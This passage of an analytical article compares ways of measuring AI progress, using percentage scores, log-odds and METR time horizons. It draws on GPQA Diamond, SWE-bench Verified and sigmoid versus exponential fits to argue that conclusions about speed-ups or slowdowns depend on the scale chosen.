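GPT-5 scored 98% on MATH Level 5. Epoch's own comparison on Mock AIME started from the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, a larger update than the June 2023 version in the table.

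Epoch used these later versions because it had no results for the original GPT-4 on the three tests. It expected them to give a "loose lower bound" on GPT-5's improvement over the original, but scores it published later suggest this was wrong for GPQA Diamond. Epoch's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* gives the original 36%, which reduces the gain from 55 points to 50, still a large gain. The original's higher score may be due to chance, since Epoch also reported 33% for the June version, with a standard error of 3.3 points.

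Epoch AI called its approach "naive" and the choice of tests difficult and subjective, and acknowledged that raw points are an imperfect measure. It runs all models trained to follow instructions on these three tests with the same kind of prompt, without example questions. The original GPT-3 was not trained this way. The scores for the earlier leap come from company announcements and public leaderboards, so the testing conditions differ more.

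### How new tests can hide a slowdown

GPT-5's large gains on tests that GPT-4 failed are good evidence against a stall. Choosing such tests leaves room for a large gain but doesn't guarantee one. If AI had barely improved since 2023, GPT-5 would have solved about as few Mock AIME problems as GPT-4 did.

But the method can easily miss a slowdown. Suppose ability rises by 8 units from one model to the next, then by only 4 units to the one after. For each comparison, the tester picks a new test on which the older model scores 10%. Under the S-curve formula of Ho and colleagues with a slope of 1, the newer model scores 99.7% on the first test and 86% on the second. Progress has halved, but the gain in score has fallen only from 90 percentage points to 76. If the second test has a slope of 2, so that scores rise more steeply with ability, the two gains in score are identical. The method could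 hide an acceleration in the same way.

Converting the gains to log-odds doesn't solve this, because a unit of log-odds on one test need not mean the same as a unit on another. Checking whether it does requires models that were scored on both tests, which can be hard to find. Obsolete looked for GPT-4's scores on the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite index and found only one, for a later version of the model. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that developers change benchmarks even between models of the same family, partly because the old ones saturate.

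The choice of hard tests also affects the result. GPT-5 scored 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, so it can't have gained more than 10 points over GPT-4 on the first or 25 on the second. By choosing widely cited tests, Epoch may have favoured those on which models were improving, since researchers have less reason to cite a test that every model fails.

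HumanEval was bound to show a slowdown, but using one hard test for all three generations would bias the comparison toward acceleration. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, Obsolete cites 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65% for GPT-5. If the original GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 Turbo, it gained at most 2.8 points over GPT-3, while GPT-5 gained at least 62 points over GPT-4.

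Top scores on the tests that showed GPT-5's leap are now also at or near the maximum. The best in Epoch's records are 97% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on Mock AIME. A later model can beat GPT-5 by at most 14 percentage points on the first and 9 on the second, so anyone who reused these tests and measured progress in points would again find a slowdown.

### Comparisons on a common scale

A fixed test can avoid these problems if it suits all the models compared, which may mean leaving out GPT-3. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gave four OpenAI models the same 615 questions on business analysis. With partial credit, GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9%, GPT-4.1 80.7%, GPT-5 84.9% and GPT-5.4 87.2%.

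According to the paper, the models span "roughly two years", which suggests that it used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. If so, GPT-4.1 came out a year after that version, and GPT-5 four months later. Progress then slowed from 1.4 points a month between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 to 1.05 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In log-odds it was steady, at 0.072 and then 0.074 a month. The margin of error on each score is about two points, which is too large to rule out a modest slowdown or acceleration.

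Grading also affects how much room a benchmark leaves for improvement. When only complete answers counted, GPT-4 Turbo scored 13.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 47.6%. The gap between them was 34 points, compared with 23 when the same questions were graded with partial credit. The strict version could therefore remain useful for longer.

Directly comparing the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 requires a measure that covers all three models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. According to Epoch, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second leap was smaller but took less time, so the pace was nearly the same. The time horizon doubled about every 6.6 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4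 and about every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

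## Exponential, steady or slowing: GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified

In 2025 and 2026, people drew opposite conclusions from percentage scores on two prominent benchmarks, taking those on GPQA Diamond as evidence of exponential improvement and those on SWE-bench Verified as a sign that progress was running out.

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search is little help. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real repairs to twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the code as it was before the repair and the bug report or request, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see.

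### Mollick's exponentials

In March 2026, Mollick wrote in *The Shape of the Thing* that AI was improving exponentially and that most graphs of AI ability have the same shape. As evidence, Mollick fitted exponential curves to scores on four tests. On GPQA Diamond, the best models had reached 94%, while graduate students using Google score about 70% in their own field and 34% outside it. On GDPval, in which industry experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals, the latest models matched or beat the professionals 82% of the time. The other two tests were Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions, and Pencil Puzzle Bench, which has logic puzzles. Mollick saw few signs of a slowdown, "at least until they reach the top possible score".

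A blog post from the same month, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, replied that scores limited to 100% can't keep growing exponentially. Mollick's curve for GDPval doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% around 21 April, and his curve for Pencil Puzzle Bench would have passed it also in April. The post argued that such scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve, so the charts were evidence of slowing improvement.

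The critic also found that the exponentials fitted some of the existing data badly. On GPQA Diamond, the latest eight models all scored below the curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, the curve was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between, and a straight line seemed to fit about as well. The GDPval curve fitted closely, but to only five data points.

For GDPval, the critic noted that the last gain, 12 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, was smaller than any previous gain between models. The criticism holds up even though it ignores that the releases were only twelve weeks apart, because Mollick's exponential would have risen by about 19 points in that time. The same 12-point gain doubled the odds of matching or beating a professional, from about 2.4 to 4.9.

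Later scores on Humanity's Last Exam also fell behind an exponential trend. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a list of published results, gives 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, with access to tools such as web search. If scores had doubled every eight months, the rate the critic estimated from Mollick's chart, this would have risen to 77% by 9 June. The best listed score by then was 64.7%, set by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April.

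Part of the improvement may come from spending more on each answer, though that doesn't affect the shape of the curve. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt and GPT-5.2 cost $5.07, compared with $1.27 for the lower-scoring Gemini 3 Pro.

### One curve, three descriptions

The critic's logistic curve and an exponential can describe the same progress. A logistic curve for accuracy p at time t is

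p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date on which the score reaches 50% and k sets the pace. The odds are then e^(k(t − t₀)), which grows exponentially, and the log-odds are k(t − t₀), a straight line.

If the odds of a right answer double every six months, starting from one right answer for every eight wrong ones, the score goes from 11% to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. From 50% onwards, progress is slowing in percentage points, steady in log-odds and accelerating in odds. Below 50%, it accelerates in percentage points too. At low scores, the odds nearly equal the score (0.11 at a score of 10%), so the start of a logistic curve looks exponential even without converting scores to odds.

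In a comment under the post, the critic suggested that analysts could convert the percentages to odds and keep fitting exponentials. Mollick had already written on social media that the improvement was "technically" logistic. The critic considered this a major concession, because a logistic curve ends in a plateau. But the score would level off near 100% even if the odds of a right answer kept doubling forever, so that plateau can't show that AI itself has stopped improving.

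The conversion doesn't prove Mollick right either. He fitted the exponentials to percentages, where they fail near the maximum. And as with ExpElo in chess, exponentially growing odds mean exponentially growing ability only if odds are the right measure of ability. Mollick still used the word "exponential" in October 2026, when he published "30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)" in *One Useful Thing*.

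### GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2026

The 15 GPQA Diamond scores that set a new record between March 2023 and March 2026 provide a way to check whether scores follow a logistic curve. The first is the original GPT-4's 36%. The next ten come from Epoch AI's tests up to July 2025, and the last four are developers' figures collected in There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*. Combining the two kinds of figures is reasonable because, when Epoch AI compared eight developers' scores with its own, none differed by more than chance could explain, and the developers' scores were only 0.7 points higher on average.

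The odds corrected for guessing are (p − 0.25)/(1 − p), which is negative for a model that scores below 25% and so has no logarithm. Epoch AI's list includes two such models, Mistral 7B at 13% and Yi-34B at 15%. Epoch explains that models get no points for answers in the wrong format, so these scores reflect formatting errors as well as wrong answers. Neither model set a record, so their scores don't affect the fits here. Anyone fitting all the models would have to leave these two out or give them an arbitrary score just above chance.

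A logistic curve that starts from the chance level misses the 15 scores by about 3 points on average, compared with 5 for a straight line and 6 for an exponential. The comparison is fair because all three curves have two adjustable numbers. The exponential passes 100% at the end of January 2026. For early March, when the best score was 94.4%, the exponential gives 103% and the logistic curve gives 94.6%.

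Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, came to a similar conclusion from eight record scores up to December 2025. A logistic curve fitted them better than a straight line, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But Krakauer also estimated the ceiling from the data, which gives a poor estimate when a curve has only just begun to flatten. The fit put the ceiling at 92%, but developers had already reported 93.2% by mid-December 2025, and they reported 94.4% by the following March.

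The next table divides the records into three years, each ending in the middle of March. The odds and log-odds are corrected for guessing.

| Year ending | Best score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Gain in log error | Gain in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | 36% to 47% | 11 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 47% to 80% | 33 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| March 2026 | 80% to 94.4% | 14 | 1.51 | 1.27 | 9.6 |

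In the last year, progress slowed sharply in points and mildly in log-odds, but accelerated in log error and odds. The slowdown in log-odds depends on the assumed ceiling and, even more, on the dates used. With a ceiling of 98%, which would allow for a few faulty questions, the last two gains are nearly steady at 1.96 and 1.84. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% eleven days after the second year ended. Including it in that year changes the last two gains in log-odds to 2.18 and 1.21, and progress in log error then slows slightly too.

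Fitting all 15 scores avoids this problem. In log-odds, they rise by about 1.6 a year, so the corrected odds double roughly every five months. The trend curves slightly upward, but no more than chance could explain. If the fit starts instead with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 31%, the trend curves slightly downward, also within the range of chance. The starting score matters this much because 31% is only six points above guessing.

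Steady progress in log-odds is therefore the best simple description of these three years, but only if scores are corrected for guessing. Without the correction, log-odds show a clear acceleration, because a model that is merely guessing already has odds of one third, which makes the early gains look small. Log error accelerates clearly with or without the correction.

The records did not always follow the fitted curve closely. In May 2024 the best score was 7 points below it, and by the end of the year, after OpenAI had released o1, the best score was 3 points above it. The last four records, from December 2025 to March 2026, rose only from 93.2% to 94.4%, a gain of two or three questions, which is too small to show whether progress had changed pace.

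### A plateau on SWE-bench Verified

A writer on an online forum fitted logistic curves and similar S-curves to SWE-bench Verified scores from four rankings, estimating the ceiling from the data. All the curves levelled off below 80%. The writer had hoped to use the ceiling to estimate how many of the tasks were impossible, but more than 20% seemed far too many, so the writer concluded that AI progress itself was probably slowing. Another participant suggested that recent models had not used much more computing power than earlier ones and relied on a kind of training that was bringing smaller returns.

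The best independent estimate of faulty tasks at the time came from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too strict. Applying that rate to all 85 gives a fault rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Allowing for faults among tasks that only one or two systems had solved raises the estimate to 10%. A perfect model would then score at least 90%, so faulty tasks could not explain a plateau below 80%.

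The plateau also appeared in the published record scores. GPT-4o scored 33.2% around August 2024, when OpenAI released the test, and the best score a year later was 74.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score then rose only to 80.9% in six months. The monthly gain in log-odds fell from 0.15 to 0.06, so the slowdown was not just an effect of measuring in percentage points.

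OpenAI suspected that the test was at fault rather than the models. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

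If no model could pass any of these 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and the slowdown would disappear.

| Ceiling | Log-odds per month, August 2024 to August 2025 | Log-odds per month, next six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 83.6% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Later scores rule out this argument that progress had been steady all along, though it would have been reasonable in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking by a firm that tests AI models, lists 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 by September. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged faulty, and the ceilings of 90% and 95% were also too low.

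### Looking for a slowdown in the right tail

The forum writer also proposed a way to detect a slowdown without knowing the ceiling in advance. Suppose models' time horizons grow by a constant factor each month and the lengths of the benchmark's tasks are log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The time horizon then moves through this bell curve at a constant speed. The score is the share of the curve it has passed, which traces a symmetrical S-curve over time. Without a slowdown, then, getting from 50% to 90% should take as long as getting from 10% to 50%.

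If progress slows along the way, the second half of the curve takes longer than the first. An analyst could therefore fit the first half, extend it symmetrically, and check whether later scores fall below the extension. The writer expected the signal from any single benchmark to be weak and suggested combining several.

The assumption about task lengths is roughly right for SWE-bench Verified. Software developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 194 of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for 261, one to four hours for 42, and more than four hours for three. A log-normal curve that matches the first two groups predicts 44 tasks in the third group and one in the fourth.

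The probit scale turns the S-shaped cumulative curve of a normal distribution into a straight line, so two scores are enough to project steady progress. The table extends the line that runs from GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024 through the 74.9% of August 2025.

| Date | Projected score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | 89% | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | 92% | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | 94% | 95.0% |
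| September 2026 | 97% | 97.0% |

Progress slowed for about half a year, and then models more than made up for it in two months. The right tail looked fat in February, but by April it was no fatter than steady progress would produce. The 93.9% score surprised the writer, who had doubted it was possible. The writer calculated that the rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% implied a nearly sixfold increase in time horizon.

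The close match is partly luck, because the projection depends on its starting point. A model's score can change with the scaffold, the program that connects the model to the code. GPT-4o scored 33.2% with one scaffold and 23% with another. Starting from 23% raises the projection to 95% for April and 98% or 99% for September, slightly above the best scores.

Scaffold changes can also create a false acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, which significantly raised scores. Epoch retested key models and now shows only results from the new version by default. A series that combined the old and new scores would show a jump just when the plateau was ending.

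Vals AI used one simple scaffold for nearly all of its tests and found the same pattern. It also reports the share of tasks solved at each length.

| Model | Release | All tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% | 88% | 74% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% |
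| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% | 96% | 95% | 93% |

Scores rose the most on the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved half of the 42 tasks that take one to four hours, and Fable 5 solved 39 of them less than two months later. Most of the long tasks that GPT-5.5 failed were therefore solvable. Task length hardly affects Fable 5's success rate, which suggests that other problems, such as unclear descriptions, cause many of its remaining failures.

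### How much of the late gain is memory

The 2026 scores may exaggerate the recovery, because models can remember solutions from their training data. The repairs come from public projects, and half of them date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name that was missing from the task description, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. A model can pass faulty items by learning the expected answers, as with ImageNet's labels.

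OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work. But memorisation alone does not convincingly explain the jump in 2026. The solutions had been public for years, so earlier models could have learned them too. Scores also rose quickly on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor on which OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is a gain of 0.32 a month in log-odds, twice the pace on SWE-bench Verified in its first year.

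Passing the tests is also easier than writing a repair that a project would accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. The adjusted AI acceptance rate was still, on average, about 24 percentage points lower than the automated test score. A benchmark scored by maintainers would therefore have left more room for improvement when the automated scores approached 100%.

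## Task time horizons: one dataset, several growth curves

METR's time horizon has no maximum, unlike percentage scores on tests such as SWE-bench Verified. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Within a year, other researchers had fitted an S-curve to an updated set of METR's horizons and concluded that growth had probably passed its fastest point.

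### From successes to minutes

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. One task, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 21 tasks, they estimated the length instead. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

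For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic regression,

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. The formula closely resembles item response theory, except that the logarithm of human time replaces a difficulty estimated from the models' own results.

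The 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task.

The logarithm of the horizon is therefore a kind of log-odds scale. As long as β stays the same, each doubling of the horizon raises the log-odds of success on any given task by the same amount. In the example above, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Steady progress in log minutes is exponential progress in minutes, much as a steady rise in chess Elo is an exponential rise in ExpElo.

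### The seven-month doubling

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a task time horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly when the horizon was measured in minutes instead of on a log scale.

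The pace was almost the same for 80% horizons, which doubled every 204 days. It also looked similar for "messier" tasks, which have features such as unclear feedback or limited resources. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves.

Any single model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Much of this error affects all models alike, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every horizon.

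Changing the tasks can still change the measured pace of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The original GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite.

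### A sigmoid through the same horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They fitted a sigmoid, the same kind of S-curve that the GPQA Diamond scores roughly followed,

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the upper limit. Growth in minutes is fastest at the inflection point, which they placed on 6 June 2025, before the last three models in their data.

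Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and present a plateau as an alternative that the data support about as well. The title became firmer when the paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The sigmoid had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27.4 compared with 339.9. The square roots give typical errors of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, because they fitted their curve to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR minimised it in log minutes. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and both errors were measured on the same AI models used to fit the curves.

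Another of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried a model with separate exponentials for basic ability and for reasoning. Its mean squared error was 2,874.7, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. With the same fitting method, it could not have done worse than METR's curve, because it includes a single exponential as a special case.

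### Why minutes and log minutes give different curves

Squaring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fitted curve. METR's original estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a curve misses both by 20%, the miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 1,000 times as much to the total error. A curve could put GPT-2's horizon at one minute instead of two seconds and add less than one squared minute to the total. In log minutes, the two 20% misses would count equally, and the GPT-2 miss would be almost five doublings.

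METR has published horizons for ten of the 15 models, which is enough to check roughly how much of the sigmoid's advantage comes from the fitting method.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | Log minutes | about 310 |
| Exponential | Minutes | about 90 |
| Sigmoid | Minutes | about 40 |

Fitting the exponential to minutes closes about four fifths of its gap with the sigmoid. The sigmoid still fits the newest models better, but it fits the older ones badly. It puts the original GPT-4 at about 15 seconds instead of 5.4 minutes, more than four doublings too low.

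The same kind of mismatch had earlier led to the opposite conclusion. After GPT-5's release, someone argued in a forum post that METR's horizons followed a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, rather than an exponential. The writer had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. In a reply, another user refitted the exponential to the horizons as well, and its total squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.11, below the hyperbola's 0.21. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms, and the original writer accepted the correction.

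Log minutes, which METR uses, are the better choice for fitting these data because the uncertainty of a horizon grows with its length. METR's 95% range was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An ordinary fit in minutes gives the two estimates equal weight, so the least certain estimates determine most of the curve. But this doesn't show that equal steps in log minutes are equal steps in ability.

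A good fit in log minutes doesn't rule out a later plateau. Ge and colleagues say that METR had dismissed a sigmoid because its inflection point would lie far in the future. Kwa and colleagues are more cautious in the revised version of their paper, where they point out that the early part of a sigmoid looks very much like an exponential, so until growth starts to level off, nobody can predict from the curve when or whether it will.

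Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results for individual tasks and came to a similar view. Moss fitted four models in which ability over time follows a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law or a curve that levels off. Ability was measured so that a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon. All four models fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The average forecast date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with the straight line and November 2027 with the quadratic, while the curve that levels off almost never reached it.

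The data did not favour a slowdown, however. The power law could bend towards slower or faster growth, and the fitted curve bent towards faster growth. A commenter from METR suspected that adding models from before 2023 would rule out some of the four shapes. Moss added them, and all four still fit about equally well.

### The sigmoid's limit and the next models

A sigmoid reaches half its upper limit at its inflection point, which for this curve is 6 June 2025. The models released just before and after that date were o3 and Grok 4, with horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in the data of the time. The curve was therefore at roughly 100 minutes at the inflection point, so its limit is about 200 minutes.

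Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit. By the time Ge and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026, METR had estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 on the new ones. A later estimate was 293 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 719 minutes, more than three times the sigmoid's limit.

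Opus 4.5 alone was weak evidence against the sigmoid, because its 95% range on the old tasks was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so its true horizon could have been below 200. The new tasks also gave some models longer horizons, and GPT-5's 214 minutes on them would already exceed the sigmoid's limit. But the new tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by only about half and Opus 4.5's by a tenth, far too little to explain a horizon of 719 minutes.

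Opus 4.6 was also well above METR's long-run trend. A doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would give only about 230 minutes by February 2026.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander used the case to criticise forecasts that a trend is about to level off. He compares it to official forecasts that repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates and growing solar installations would level off. Exponential growth has to end eventually, but Alexander argues that someone who doesn't understand its causes should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the AI trend is dated from 2019, that means about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

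This rule also depends on the scale. It assumes a trend that has kept its shape for seven years, which is roughly true of the time horizon only when it is measured in log minutes. In minutes, the yearly gain has kept changing.

Ge and colleagues prefer an explanation that allows for a later slowdown than their simple sigmoid does. They multiply one sigmoid for basic ability by another for the reasoning skills of models such as o1. When basic ability levels off, improvements in reasoning can keep the product growing. They estimate that the inflection points fall in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Unless another breakthrough follows, they expect the combined curve to level off too.

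This curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier horizons do little to distinguish the two. Few later horizons are available because METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but a shortage of hard tasks limits what METR can measure.

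### Exponential in minutes, nearly straight in raw score

An August 2026 essay on an online forum compared METR's horizons with a simpler measure, the share of METR's tasks that each model solved. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with this share, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to a gain of about 6 percentage points. Exponential growth in the horizon in minutes was therefore close to linear growth in the share of tasks solved. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* had similarly reported that accuracy on HCAST, the largest of METR's three task collections, was enough to predict the straight trend in log horizons.

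A model's score rises by about 6 points when its time horizon doubles because of the range of task lengths. METR's original tasks ran from about one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. Doubling a model's horizon shifts its whole success curve by one doubling of task length, so its score rises by about that share of the tasks.

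The next table applies this to the time horizons of three models on METR's original tasks: 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, 39 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

| Scale | GPT-4 to o1 | o1 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes | 31 | 134 |
| Doublings | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Raw accuracy, at 6 points per doubling | about 13 points | about 13 points |

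Progress on METR's tasks accelerates sharply when the time horizon is measured in minutes, but it is steady when measured in doublings or by raw accuracy. Raw accuracy could rise steadily for years because METR's tasks, unlike those in ImageNet and MMLU, cover a very wide range of lengths.

That steadiness depends on the choice of tasks. If METR had spread its tasks evenly in minutes instead, most would take many hours, and a model's score would be roughly proportional to its horizon. The same models' scores would then accelerate until they approached the maximum. A commenter from METR replied to the essay that METR had deliberately built the suite to cover a wide range, and that the empirical finding was mainly that success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of the time humans take.

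The link also makes horizons sensitive to a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's suite at the time. A model with a horizon near that range could lengthen it considerably by solving one or two more of them. The author suggested that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on the kinds of machine-learning and cybersecurity problems METR uses.

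### Does ability grow exponentially, or does human time?

The essay argues that minutes are an implausible scale for ability. The 50% horizon grew by 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, after all earlier progress had brought it to 293 minutes. If equal gains in minutes were equal gains in ability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The comparison is less extreme for the 80% horizon, where the update added about 40% as much as all earlier progress. The 50% horizon doubled about 13 times from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, and the update added another 1.3 doublings.

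The essay's explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. It can be written as

t = 10^(D − A),

where D is the task's difficulty and A is the person's ability. Each equal step in difficulty then multiplies the time by the same factor. If an AI model's ability rises steadily, the hardest tasks it can do get harder at a steady pace, and their length in human time grows exponentially. The exponential would come from how people's working time depends on difficulty, and AI progress itself could be linear.

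Psychological research gives this some support. Response times on tests ranging from simple reaction tasks to untimed exams tend to follow a log-normal distribution, and differences in ability tend to multiply those times. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's regular staff to fix problems in METR's code. One fix took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

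If one group of people takes ten times as long as another on every task, horizons based on the slower group's times are ten times longer, but the doubling time is the same. The doubling time changes only if the multiple differs between short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened with SWE-bench Verified, where the official time estimates were far too low for some easy tasks and horizons appeared to double about every 70 days.

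The main argument for minutes is that employers pay for labour by the hour. An AI system that can do tasks twice as long can replace twice as much paid work with each success. Running the AI usually costs little in comparison. More than 80% of the successful runs that Kwa and colleagues examined cost less than a tenth of what they would have paid a human expert. On this view, exponential growth in minutes means exponential growth in the economic value of each success, whether or not "ability" grows that fast.

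The essay accepts this case as reasonable but considers the link to economic value loose. Horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, METR's studies first found that AI made software developers about 20% slower, then found, with many caveats, that it made them up to 20% faster. Completing an eight-hour test task is also different from doing a day's work. After accounting for task length, each additional "messy" feature of a task in METR's suite was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and ordinary jobs have many such features.

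### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Their simpler model is

log-odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t),

where α is the system's ability, β is a slope shared by all systems and f converts log human time into difficulty. For comparison, they used a version of METR's method in which f is a straight line. In their own model, f is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend but never fall. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, but had fitted a separate one for each AI system. Nguyen and Fithian used one for all 26.

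The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a typical 2-minute one. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes almost four doublings, or more than two years of progress at Kwa and colleagues' original pace. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

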